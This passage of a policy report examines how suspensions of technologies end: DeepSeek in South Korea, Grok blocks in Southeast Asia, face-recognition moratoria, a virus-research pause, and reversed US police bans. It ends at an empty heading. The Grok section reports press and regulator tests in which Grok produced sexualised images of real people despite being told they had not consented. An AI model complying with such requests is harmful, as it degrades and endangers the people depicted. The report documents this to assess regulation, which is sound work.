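### DeepSeek in South Korea

South Korea's halt on DeepSeek was the narrowest of these suspensions because it stopped only new downloads. It limited growth in the number of users, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the halt did not protect them from whatever DeepSeek was doing with their data.

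DeepSeek had been sending the text of users' prompts to Volcano, a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It had not told users that it was transferring data abroad or asked for their consent. The Personal Information Protection Commission approved these findings on 23 April 2025 and published them the next day. It recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, immediately delete the prompts it had transferred, publish a privacy policy in Korean, and identify and delete children's data. The company was also to appoint a representative in South Korea and submit to follow-up audits, according to an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

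By 28 April, when downloads resumed, DeepSeek had done some of what the commission wanted:

| Recommendation | DeepSeek's response by 28 April | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a privacy policy in Korean | Published, with a supplement for South Korea | Anyone could check |
| Put transfers abroad on a legal basis | Named four recipients, three in China and one in the United States, and said users could refuse | Disclosure that anyone could check; refusal only reported |
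| Let users opt out | Said it had added a way to delete inputs and keep them out of AI training | Reported change |
| Identify and delete children's data | Said it did not serve under-14s or actively collect their data | Did not address data it already held |
| Delete the prompts sent to Volcano | No confirmation | Promise |

Press accounts differ on how fully DeepSeek had accepted the commission's recommendations. Lee reported that DeepSeek had sent the commission a formal notice accepting them, while Asia Business Daily wrote that it had accepted them in part. Both can be right if DeepSeek formally accepted all the recommendations but had carried out only some of them when downloads resumed.

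Deletion was the remedy that mattered most to people whose prompts were already in China, and the hardest to verify. An inspector in Seoul can test an opt-out button but has no practical way to search Volcano's servers for copies. A commission official told Asia Business Daily that the commission could confirm deletion only after receiving the relevant materials, so even a successful check would have consisted largely of reading documents from the companies.

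This arrangement is stronger than a bare promise because of the audits and because the case stayed open for seven months after DeepSeek's return. But the end of the case doesn't by itself prove that Volcano deleted the prompts, and the commission is not known to have published a test of the opt-out or the age limit.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

In January 2026 three governments blocked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. Users had been using it to make sexualised versions of photographs of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia restricted it a day later, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. According to Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, all three presented the blocks as temporary and indicated that they would restore access only once the companies had shown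 that they complied with national law and had installed stronger preventive safeguards.

On 14 January, before the Philippine announcement, X said it had taken "technological measures to prevent the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). The Grok account replies publicly to posts on X, but people could also use Grok in an app and on a website, where the results are private unless the user shares them. X also said it would impose further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal", but did not name those places.

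Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, met X's representatives on 21 January and lifted its restriction on Grok two days later. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator said that X had confirmed the required safeguards were in place, and that it had considered the company's explanations and "initial confirmation". It said it would continue to monitor the app. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, was more definite, saying that users could no longer edit images or videos to produce obscene material, according to Ganesan's *MCMC Lifts Ban On Grok After Applying New Safety Measures* (2026). Neither the MCMC nor the minister mentioned any testing of this by officials.

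Ganesan also reported on 23 January that the Philippines had lifted its ban after internal discussions. The country had announced the ban at most eight days before lifting it.

Indonesia took longer and accepted weaker evidence. Around the start of February, its communications ministry began restoring access to Grok after X sent the minister a letter describing stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal rules and procedures for responding to incidents. The ministry published no deadlines for these measures. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", and said the ministry would block Grok again if it found violations, according to the Indonesian news agency ANTARA. X claimed to have taken some of the steps already, and Indonesian authorities were to verify and test them after access returned,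 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Indonesia lets Grok back online under tight supervision*.

The governments had asked for demonstrated compliance before they would lift their suspensions, but at least two of them settled for the company's account of it. Indonesia was fairly open about this, describing the return as conditional and saying that the testing was still to come.

### What outsiders found

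Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February 2026, reports the most informative public test of Grok's new safeguards. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and the United Kingdom, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often told Grok that the person had not consented.

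Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts from Reuters reporters. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. Grok kept making images even after one reporter told it that a colleague had been abused as a child. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts, a drop from 82% to 67%. Reuters could not tell whether X had changed something or the drop was due to chance, which is plausible with so few prompts.

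According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, the reporters also sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. These refusals show that some developers knew how to build such a filter in January 2026.

The test showed that Grok could still make humiliating sexual images of real people four days after Malaysia had lifted its restriction. It did not show that X had lied to Malaysia. No reporter tested from Southeast Asia, and X had said that its restrictions would vary with local law, so Grok may have refused the same prompts in Kuala Lumpur. The reporters did not request nudity or explicit sex acts, and they found that the public Grok account was no longer producing sexualised images on the earlier scale, which is roughly what X had announced. Protection against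 such images in Malaysia depended on a local filter, if there was one, that nobody had publicly tested.

A think tank's mid-January analysis also found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it examined, according to Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*.

Brazil's ANPD, which had not blocked Grok, ran its own tests from 9 to 16 January. Its staff used free versions of Grok on two websites and photographs of a colleague. When they asked for a nude image of a particular person without supplying a photo, Grok made one but blurred it, blocked the download and refused to remove the blur. When they uploaded real photographs, Grok changed the person's clothes and put the person in an intimate, sexualised setting. ANPD (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards were insufficient. Some of the tests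 took place before X's announcement of 14 January, so the ANPD's tests are weaker evidence about the new safeguards than the Reuters tests.

The Brazilian inspectors proposed that any order to X cover every plan, version and mode of Grok. Under such an order, X could not comply by restricting the public account and leaving the app unchanged.

By December 2026 none of the three Southeast Asian governments appears to have published test results or blocked Grok again. The Malaysian and Philippine authorities did not respond when Reuters asked them about its findings. Elsewhere, the European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January, and two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).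 Those lawsuits concern how the companies built the product, so they don't settle whether X kept its promises to Malaysia or Indonesia.

### Is it reasonable to lift a suspension early?

Regulators have a decent case for accepting less than proof. Most people who use a chatbot are doing nothing wrong, and a block stops them too. A long block may also lose some of its effect, since users can find ways round it or move to services with weaker safeguards, a risk Trajano raises about national bans in general. Malaysia got a commitment and restored access in under two weeks. Italy kept Replika offline for more than four months and still got an age gate that children could get past, so a longer suspension doesn't guarantee a better remedy if nobody tests it.

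A government can also reimpose a suspension after lifting it. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had already used blocks against pornography, gambling and illegal sales, so they had the legal and technical means to block Grok within days, and presumably could do so again. This makes a conditional return less risky for them than for an authority that would need months of legal work to stop a service.

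A threat to reimpose a suspension does little unless the company expects somebody to check whether it has complied. None of the regulators in these cases is known to have carried out such a threat, which could mean that the companies complied or that officials didn't look very hard. With Replika, the Garante did look, found that the age checks were still deficient, and chose to order improvements rather than reimpose the block. It had some reason to, since Luka had fixed part of the problem, but other companies could infer that a partly working remedy won't get them blocked again.

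Critics of this approach can also point out that regulators are trusting companies whose earlier assurances failed. X banned non-consensual nude images and sexual images of minors on its platform in 2019 and 2020, years before it added a tool that produced them. In a separate Brazilian case, X told the ANPD that its safety team considered Grok's overall risks minimal. The safeguards X described then covered only text, since Grok could not yet generate video or audio, which shows how quickly a company's report can go out of date.

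The argument that regulators have limited capacity to test is the hardest to assess, because it is true of some remedies and not others. The ANPD could hardly have examined Meta's training data from outside, and the Korean commission could not search Volcano's computers. Officials also can't freely test whether an image generator will sexualise a photograph of a child. The ANPD used no images of children, real or synthetic, in its tests of Grok. For remedies like these, a regulator may have to rely on documents or on an auditor with access to the company's systems.

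An age gate or a filter for images of adults is much easier to check. The ANPD needed only a colleague's photographs and free access to Grok, and the Garante found Replika's loopholes with a private browsing window and an invented email address. Checking is harder while a service is suspended. Luka planned to switch on its measures in Italy only when the service returned, and Indonesia also left its testing until after the return. But a regulator could ask the company to open the service to a few officials first. This would add a few days to a suspension, and it would have revealed at least two of Replika's three weaknesses before any Italian child could exploit them.

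## Moratoria extended while waiting for a law or a study

Luka, DeepSeek and X could each shorten a suspension by changing a product, or at least promising to. Other suspensions end only when someone else acts, usually a legislature passing a law or an expert body finishing a study.

A *third-party exit condition* of this kind makes sense when the objection is to an activity rather than to one company's conduct. No improvement to Amazon's software could settle whether police should search for people by their faces. But the third party often never agreed to pass the law or do the study, and usually loses nothing by delaying, so the suspension tends to last longer than planned.

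### Dates, events and what happens if nobody acts

When a moratorium ends depends on how its terms combine a calendar date with the awaited event. If it lasts until a law arrives, but no later than a certain date, and the law never arrives, the activity becomes legal again on that date without any rules. If the terms instead name whichever comes later, or name only the law, the moratorium continues for as long as the legislature does nothing, and it may never end. A moratorium with only a date ends on that date whether or not the law has passed.

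| Case | Original terms | If the third party never acts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, police use of Rekognition | One year from June 2020 | Lapses | Extended in May 2021 with no end date |
| Microsoft, face recognition for US police | From June 2020 until there is a national law | Continues | No end date |
| Italy, face recognition cameras in public places | From December 2021 until a law, or the end of 2023 at the latest | Lapses | Extended to the end of 2025, then to the end of 2027; rules for the police took effect in September 2026 |
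| Morocco, face recognition | Seven months from 2 September 2019 | Lapses | Extended once, to the end of 2020, then replaced by case-by-case authorisation |
| New York State, biometrics in schools | From December 2020 until 1 July 2022 or official authorisation, whichever is later | Continues | Face recognition banned in September 2023; other biometrics left to schools |
| United States, funding for certain virus research | From October 2014 until the government adopts a new policy | Continues | Lifted in December 2017 |

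### Amazon and Microsoft wait for Congress

Amazon set its moratorium at one year because it thought a law was close. Its announcement said that "Congress appears ready to take on this challenge". House Democrats had included limits on face recognition in a police reform package, including a ban on using it with police body cameras, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*. The House passed the package in June 2020 and again in March 2021, but the Senate never did.

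Even if the bill had become law, it might not have settled whether Amazon should end its moratorium. The bill mainly restricted federal officers, while many of Rekognition's potential customers were local police departments. Amazon had asked for "appropriate rules" without defining "appropriate", so it would have had to decide for itself whether the law was good enough.

Amazon could have chosen a condition that it could meet itself. Vanian (2020) reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* that many researchers and activists worried that face recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. The US standards agency, NIST, was already testing face recognition algorithms for such differences, and Amazon could have promised to keep Rekognition out of police work until it passed a test of that kind. Amazon would then have had a specific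 problem to fix, and outsiders could have checked whether it had done so, although this would not have satisfied people who object even to accurate face recognition.

Microsoft's moratorium had no end date. Brad Smith said the national law it was waiting for had to be "grounded in human rights", which left Microsoft to judge whether any law Congress passed was strong enough to end the moratorium. In May 2024, while still waiting, the company made part of its position a standing rule by changing the terms of its Azure OpenAI service to forbid US police departments from using the service for face recognition.

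In the same month, IBM dropped general-purpose face recognition entirely (AI Business, 2021), without waiting for others to act.

Congress did not pass a law before Amazon's deadline, but the deadline forced the company to decide publicly whether to continue its halt. When Amazon extended the halt in May 2021, the ACLU (2021) welcomed the news and called on the Biden administration and legislatures to end police use of the technology, whichever company sold it. S.T.O.P. (2021), a New York privacy group, objected that an extension fell short of the permanent ban it wanted. Microsoft never had to make such a decision because its halt had no expiry date, and Amazon has not had to make another since May 2021.

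### Italy moves the date twice

The Italian moratorium covers video surveillance with face recognition in public places and places open to the public. Parliament passed it in 2021 to last until a law regulated this surveillance or a final date was reached. In 2023 it extended that date to the end of 2025, but there was still no such law by then.

On 31 December 2025 the government issued one of its regular decrees extending expiring deadlines, known as *milleproroghe* ("a thousand extensions"). The decree did not cover the moratorium, but Parliament added it two months later while converting the decree into permanent law, on a proposal by Riccardo Magi of the small party +Europa. The extension, published in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26* (2026), changes only the moratorium's end date, from 31 December 2025 to 31 December 2027.

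The new law took effect on 1 March 2026. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of six organisations that had campaigned for the extension, wrote that without it the moratorium would have expired on 31 December. Going by the wording of the statute, the moratorium seems to have expired then anyway and resumed two months later. Two months is a short time to buy and install cameras, so the gap may have had little practical effect. But the moratorium could lapse without a vote, whereas legislators who repealed face recognition bans in US cities and states had to do so openly.

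Under the moratorium, the owner of a cinema or a supermarket may not install the cameras. The police may use them to prevent or prosecute crimes if the Garante gives a favourable opinion, and judicial authorities may use them without one. So the people with the best access to lawmakers had the least reason to ask for a new law, which may partly explain why none came for so long.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from identifying people by their faces in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions that a country can use only after passing its own law on authorisation. The Italian police therefore needed a national law before they could use those exceptions. In September 2025, after Italy had gone almost four years without the law awaited under the moratorium, Parliament passed a general AI law that told the government to write rules for police use of AI within twelve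 months. The cabinet approved a draft in June 2026 and a final text on 4 August, and the rules took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). They supply the part of the awaited law that the police needed.

The June draft, Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), let senior police officers ask a public prosecutor for permission to use real-time face recognition to prevent certain serious threats or find missing people and victims of certain crimes. Permission would cover a defined area and specific people for up to fifteen days, and could be renewed. In an emergency, the police could start first and apply within 24 hours, but they would have to stop and delete the data if the prosecutor refused.

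The Garante endorsed the draft in July on conditions, one of which was that the law define when an exception to that duty to delete applied. The exception would let the police keep material they had lawfully obtained on "another legal basis". The text the cabinet approved in August still did not list the cases it covered, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*.

The draft went further for recordings, allowing cameras at places and events with public order concerns to record the faces of everyone who entered and store them for seven days alongside their names and seat numbers. The police could search these faces only after a crime, to identify someone they already suspected on other evidence. Rome's Olimpico stadium had used a very similar system during the moratorium. According to documents that IrpiMedia obtained, it kept spectators' images for seven days with their ticket data.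 In March 2025 Matteo Piantedosi, the interior minister, told senators that the system was lawful under privacy rules. The Garante objected to the system a little over two months later, and the ministry suspended it. The government then included a similar system in its draft law.

It isn't clear whether the decree ends the moratorium, and no official is responsible for declaring that the condition for lifting it has been met. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali describes that condition as a comprehensive (*organica*) law on the subject. The explanatory report with the draft, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), uses the same adjective, calling the decree a first comprehensive set of rules for the use of AI in police work. The government could therefore argue that the condition is met for the police. It would be hard to argue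 the same for the supermarket owner, whose cameras the police rules don't cover, so the moratorium on private use probably runs until the end of 2027 unless another law comes first.

### Morocco's regulator waits for itself

Morocco's data protection authority, the CNDP, gave itself seven months to consult public bodies, companies, civil society and experts and to write rules on face recognition. Under its *Délibération n° D-194-2019 du 30/08/2019 relative à un moratoire* (2019), it would authorise no use of the technology from 2 September 2019 while it did this work. Banks and phone companies still had to wait for another body to meet the condition for lifting the moratorium, but that responsibility fell to the CNDP, which had imposed it.

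The moratorium's reach was limited. As the CNDP pointed out, Morocco's privacy law does not apply to personal data that the state collects for defence or for internal and external security. The government could therefore use face recognition for those purposes whatever the CNDP decided.

On 26 March 2020, five days before the moratorium was due to expire, the CNDP extended it to the end of the year. Its hearings had shown how difficult it was to settle all the rules of use, and its *Délibération n°D-97-2020* (2020) gives this as the reason for the extension, not the Covid-19 health emergency that Morocco had just declared. Companies had asked for permission to identify customers by their faces and other biometric data. The CNDP allowed trials case by case, including trials of anything that might reduce the health risk.

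By then the commission knew that it did not want every service provider to build its own database of customers' biometric data, perhaps hosted abroad. It preferred a single trusted national service to confirm people's identity, possibly built on the new electronic identity card. It also asked the public authorities to verify some vendors' claims that their products kept no biometric data after making a match.

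The CNDP issued rules in stages. Its July 2020 decision, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNDP Deliberation No. D-126-EUS/2020*, covered welfare bodies that use face recognition to check that the people they pay are still alive. The general decision came on 30 December, one day before the extended moratorium ended. It permitted face recognition with the CNDP's prior authorisation and recommended the national identity service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNDP Deliberation No. D-195-EUS/2020*.

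The sixteen-month moratorium produced a modest result. It had consisted of refusing authorisations, so companies already needed one before it began. They gained only an account of how the regulator would judge their requests. The decision did not end the wider debate about cameras, and in March 2025 the commission was again discussing face recognition on public roads, in CNDP's *Vidéosurveillance et protection des données à caractère personnel* (2025).

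### New York orders a study

New York State's moratorium began with Lockport, a school district near Niagara Falls that switched on a face recognition system in January 2020. The system, bought with state money, was meant to spot banned people and guns. Parents and the New York Civil Liberties Union objected, and in December 2020 the state barred all schools, public and private, from buying or using biometric identification technology. The ban covered fingerprints as well as faces, except for checking prospective employees' fingerprints.

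The moratorium would last until 1 July 2022 or until the education commissioner authorised the technology, whichever was later. Before the commissioner could do so, the state's Office of Information Technology Services had to consult the education department, hear from parents, teachers and others, and write a report on the technology's risks and possible uses.

The report came out in August 2023, more than a year after that date, and the moratorium stayed in force in the meantime. It concluded that the risks of face recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits. One concern was false matches, which may be more common for children, women and people of colour. The report also cited research finding that most school shooters were current students at the school they attacked, so a system that looks for unwelcome outsiders would probably not have flagged them.

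On 27 September 2023 the commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned face recognition in schools with no end date. She let schools decide locally about other biometric technology, provided they considered privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. The study had prolonged the halt, and it also gave her grounds for treating face recognition differently from other biometrics, such as a fingerprint reader in the canteen. The ban is "permanent" in the sense that nobody has to renew it, though a later commissioner could presumably reopen the question.

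Lockport could not change this outcome by improving its own system. But unlike Amazon, it knew who was writing the report, what the report had to cover and who would decide afterwards.

### The virus research pause

A pause in biology research had the same design but a different result. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for *gain-of-function* research, meaning experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Supporters argued that this research helps predict which viruses could cause a pandemic, while critics feared that a laboratory accident could start one. The pause did not forbid privately funded work, and the government asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

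The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned a study of risks and benefits, with advice from a federal advisory board on biosecurity. The National Academies held public meetings, and the board made its recommendations in May 2016. In January 2017 the White House published guidance on how agencies should review such experiments, and said that an agency could lift the pause once it adopted a review system that met the guidance. The health department adopted one on 19 December 2017, and the NIH resumed funding the same day.

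An agency head could also exempt individual projects if the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had later allowed ten of them to go ahead. The exemptions relieved some of the pressure to end the pause early and probably made a three-year wait more tolerable.

The new framework required a panel of experts to review a risky proposal before the health department funded it. Critics complained that the panel worked largely in secret and reviewed very few projects, and in 2023 the advisory board recommended widening the rules. The first pause had ended when its own conditions were met, but the dispute over how risky the research is continued. In May 2025 a presidential order again halted federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the government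 replaced its policy.

### Is an extension a failure to decide?

These extensions look most like failures in the cases of Italy between 2021 and 2025 and Amazon. Both had adopted a temporary measure to give a legislature time to act, the legislature did not use that time, and the extension came with no explanation of what would be different next time. A supermarket owner in Italy has been under a temporary ban for five years without Parliament deciding whether it is justified. Legislators have to defend a permanent ban, but they can avoid most of that debate by amending the year in which a temporary one expires.

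Even if Parliament failed to decide, campaigners for the Italian extension had good reason to prefer it to a lapse. General privacy law would still have applied without the moratorium, but they expected it to protect people less. The danger that had led Parliament to act in 2021 remained. Waiting is also easier to undo than permission. A shop can install cameras next year if a law allows them, but people whose faces it has already recorded cannot be sure that every copy is gone. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali wants a total ban and accepted the extension only as minimum protection.

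One way to judge an extension is by whether anyone did the work the moratorium was meant to allow time for. Morocco's extension looks defensible by this standard, because the CNDP admitted that it wasn't ready, kept some trials going and published rules before the new date. New York delivered its report late but answered the legislature's question. Amazon's extension looks weaker, because the company could influence when Congress acted only by lobbying, and it set itself no other task.

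A deadline seems to force whoever controls the moratorium to decide something, though the easiest decision is often another extension. The CNDP made both of its main decisions within five days of an expiry date, and Amazon made its decision about three weeks before one. Deadlines have much less effect on an outside body that never accepted them.

Making someone responsible for writing the law or study appears to have mattered more. New York assigned its report to one office, and Washington asked an advisory board to recommend a policy on the virus research. Italy got its police rules soon after Parliament told the government to write them, though the police also had a strong interest in getting them, so the instruction may be only part of the reason. These are only three cases, and in each the writer worked for, or answered to, the government that wanted the result. Amazon could not require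 Congress to write a law. Governments that signed a treaty pausing frontier AI and left its exit conditions for later would face the same problem, unless the treaty also specified who had to write them and by when.

Delay hurt different people depending on whether the moratorium would lapse or continue by default. In Italy it would lapse, so campaigners had to find a legislator and an amendment, and they were two months late. In New York it would continue, so the late report did not hurt opponents of face recognition, but schools that wanted any kind of biometric technology had to wait. A moratorium that continues by default is safer if the danger is serious, but it puts less pressure on whoever is writing the report or policy to finish. New York's report came thirteen months after the earliest end date, and the virus policy took more than three years. The exceptions for urgent virus research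 partly made up for this by letting some scientists resume work before the whole pause ended.

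## Bans reversed or worked around

Unlike the moratoria that dragged on while waiting for a law or a study, several American bans on police use of face recognition weakened within a few years, some within months. A ban can weaken in three ways. A legislature can repeal it in a public vote that few people notice, or keep it but add exceptions until little remains forbidden. The police can also resume using the technology while the ban is still in force, which may leave no public record, unlike a repeal or an amendment.

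| Place | Rule before | Rule or practice after |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | From July 2021: local police may not buy or use face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it | From 2022: police may use it for 14 listed purposes, with an approved product |
| Vermont | From October 2020: police may not use it | From 2021: same ban, except for searching lawfully seized devices in child sexual exploitation cases |
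| New Orleans, 2022 | From December 2020: city officials may not use it, or information derived from it | Police may request searches for 39 listed crimes, but may not use it for general surveillance |
| New Orleans, live alerts | The 2022 rule | Rule unchanged; officers received live alerts from early 2023 |

### Virginia's repeal

Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition without specific approval. An approved department would also have needed "exclusive control" over its system, which ruled out commercial services such as Clearview AI, according to EPIC's *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021). The State Police were exempt. The original bill would have let local governments lift the restriction, but a Republican senator got that power moved to the General Assembly, the state legislature. The House accepted the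 governor's amendment 99 to 1 and the Senate accepted it unanimously, Government Technology reported.

Virginia's General Assembly voted in March 2022 to lift its ban on local police use of facial recognition, eight months after the ban took effect, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022). The ban had forbidden local police to "purchase or deploy" the technology unless this was "expressly authorized by statute". A committee draft of the House version (Virginia General Assembly, 2022) amended that sentence to say they "may use" it "for authorized uses".

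The 2021 law allowed the ban to end if a statute authorised the technology, and the Assembly passed one, so in one sense this was not a reversal. But the condition only determined who had to decide. Lawmakers could meet it as soon as they had the votes, without first establishing anything about accuracy or wrongful arrests.

The new law limits how police may use facial recognition, as the Security Industry Association, a trade group that supported the bill, explains in *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Police may not cite a match in an application for a search or arrest warrant, or track a known person's movements in public in real time. Each local department must notify its local government, publish a policy and report every year on how many searches it ran and for which crimes. The law also covers the State Police, whose use of facial recognition the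 ban had not restricted.

The product must have scored at least 98% in an evaluation by the standards agency NIST, with "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. In the committee draft, the 98% refers to true positives, or how often a system finds the right person when that person is in the database. It doesn't limit how often the system suggests the wrong person, the error that can lead to a wrongful arrest. A vendor could also qualify on "one or more datasets" relevant to the use. The trade group conceded that NIST's testing programme was "not currently configured to establish or certify an accuracy standard".

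The repeal went through committee hearings and a floor debate, and six organisations wrote to lawmakers to oppose it in ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022). The original ban probably received less attention, since the trade group complained that it had passed with little review at the height of the pandemic.

### Vermont's exception

Vermont kept its moratorium and made one exception. In February 2021 the state's attorney general, TJ Donovan, asked lawmakers to let police use face recognition in child sexual exploitation cases, according to VTDigger (2021), a local news site. Officials said they had used such software for years to search seized phones and computers. Under the moratorium, investigators had to search them by hand, and cases were piling up. The House passed the exception, and a Senate committee then backed it 5-0 in April, VTDigger reported.

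The wording is narrow. According to MultiState's *Vermont AI Policy Overview* (2024), police must already have an image they believe shows a victim or suspect. They may search only for other images of that person, and only on devices they lawfully seized in the same investigation.

An exception makes a ban ineffective when it covers most of what the police would want to do. Vermont's exception is far narrower, and police there still can't run a picture from a shop's security camera against a database of driving licences. In 2025 Vermont was also one of four states that barred police from live face recognition, according to a list cited in The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

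Nobody seems to have shown that the software had become more accurate since the moratorium began, and one legislator, Tom Burditt, worried that it could be inaccurate and biased. But a false match matters less in this setting, because it mostly wastes the time of an investigator who would otherwise have looked at every picture on the device. Lawmakers therefore had a decent reason to treat this use differently without settling whether the software was accurate.

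### New Orleans bans the technology, then allows it

The New Orleans City Council banned face recognition in December 2020, a month after the local news site The Lens revealed that police had been using it, which officials had denied for years. The police had no software of their own and sent requests to the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. The council voted 6 to 1 that no city official could "obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, or use" the technology or information derived from it, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020).

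This wording barred officers from asking a neighbouring force to run a search, as the Post found police in Austin and San Francisco had done. The city could still use evidence an outsider had obtained through face recognition, but only if no city official had asked for it or known the outsider was producing it. But the council had removed most of the original proposal's approval and reporting procedures before the vote, and The Lens noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the ban.

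In July 2022, after "months of contentious debate" (Audacy, *New Orleans City Council approves use of facial recognition tech for NOPD*), the New Orleans City Council partly reversed its ban on police use of face recognition, by four votes to two according to most reports. Mayor LaToya Cantrell had pushed for the change, and the new ordinance let police use the technology to investigate 39 violent crimes, including murder and rape (Insurance Journal, *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops*, 2022).

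Two weeks later the council considered a second ordinance that would have required a judge to approve each request. The criminal court judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough, and the council removed the requirement. "If they don't understand the technology then why did we even pass this," one resident asked, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The ordinance still required quarterly reports on each search to the chair of a council committee.

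The New Orleans Police Department then wrote its own rules, *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022), which took effect in October. An officer had to certify that other reasonable ways of identifying the person had failed, and a supervisor had to approve the request. Trained examiners would compare the photograph with a database. The department could not use face recognition "as a surveillance tool".

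### Live alerts under the 2022 rule

From early 2023, officers also received matches from a system outside these rules. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had access to about 5,000 cameras in the city, more than 200 of them with face recognition. The cameras compared passers-by with a watch list that Lagarde compiled partly from police mug shots. When the software found a possible match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones.

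The Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025. Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that its face recognition had played a role in at least 34 arrests, a figure nobody could verify. At least four of the people arrested faced only non-violent charges. The department had left all of these cases out of its reports to the council, and in most of the arrests for which the Post obtained detailed records, officers did not mention face recognition in their reports. According to the department's records, the official procedure had contributed to one arrest since October 2022. Investigators had complained that it was slow and often identified nobody.

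The city's district attorney, Jason Williams, argued that a call from Lagarde was no different from a tip from a neighbour looking out of her window. Other officials said similarly that the police neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Project NOLA. The argument is strongest when Lagarde contacts the police unprompted, but officers often went to him. In one case, a detective looking for a phone thief sent Lagarde photographs. Project NOLA worked out who the man in them might be and later put him on its watch list. A few days afterwards, its cameras detected him in the French Quarter. A police sergeant told the Post that the detective had asked only for video, and that Lagarde sometimes exaggerates his technology's role.

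Williams had helped draft the 2020 ban as a councilman. The alerts would clearly have been illegal under the ban's original wording, since officers knew about them and had installed an app to receive them. The ACLU of Louisiana considers them illegal under the 2022 rule as well. Its advocacy director, Sarah Whittington, told Michigan Public (2025) that the rule allowed some face recognition but not live face recognition by an outside group.

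### What the city did next

On 8 April 2025, about two months after the Post began requesting records, the police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn off the automatic alerts. She said a captain had raised the problem during a review. She promised to stop anything that broke the ordinance, and the department began counting the arrests and errors. But Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts, and Lagarde said they passed suspects' locations to the police by phone, text and email.

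Kirkpatrick also asked the council to loosen the rule. Two council members, Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green, proposed an ordinance to expand police use of face recognition. After several postponements, Thomas withdrew it in August, and his mayoral campaign said the proposal needed "further study on impacts", according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Lagarde told Axios that he was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies, which don't have to follow city ordinances.

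The New Orleans police have also drafted a new policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, which is a much better example than Vermont's of an exception that could leave a ban with little effect. The draft's list of prohibitions no longer includes using face recognition as a surveillance tool. Officers could use the technology to locate people in four situations, including the investigation of any crime on the council's list, with a lieutenant's approval. The department could therefore authorise itself to track suspects in nearly all the cases where it may already use face recognition to identify them. The draft does add stricter logging and a ban on searches made only for immigration enforcement. It is undated, and the department isn't known to have adopted it.

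Meanwhile, some officers seem to have kept using face recognition. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an ACLU article, describes emails from November 2025 in which officers sent photographs to Lagarde to find suspects. In one email, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained the emails through records requests and filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, saying that the officers' requests to Lagarde were not a "use" of face recognition.

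Stanley infers that the practice was continuing in April 2026, but acknowledges that he has no records from after November. Even without that inference, the case looks like a silent reversal of the limit on live tracking. Before April 2025, one could argue that individual officers were breaking a rule without their chief's knowledge, although the department had let Project NOLA put cameras on city property. By the time it dismissed the complaint, the department knew what the officers were doing and had decided that the rule did not apply.

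### What had changed

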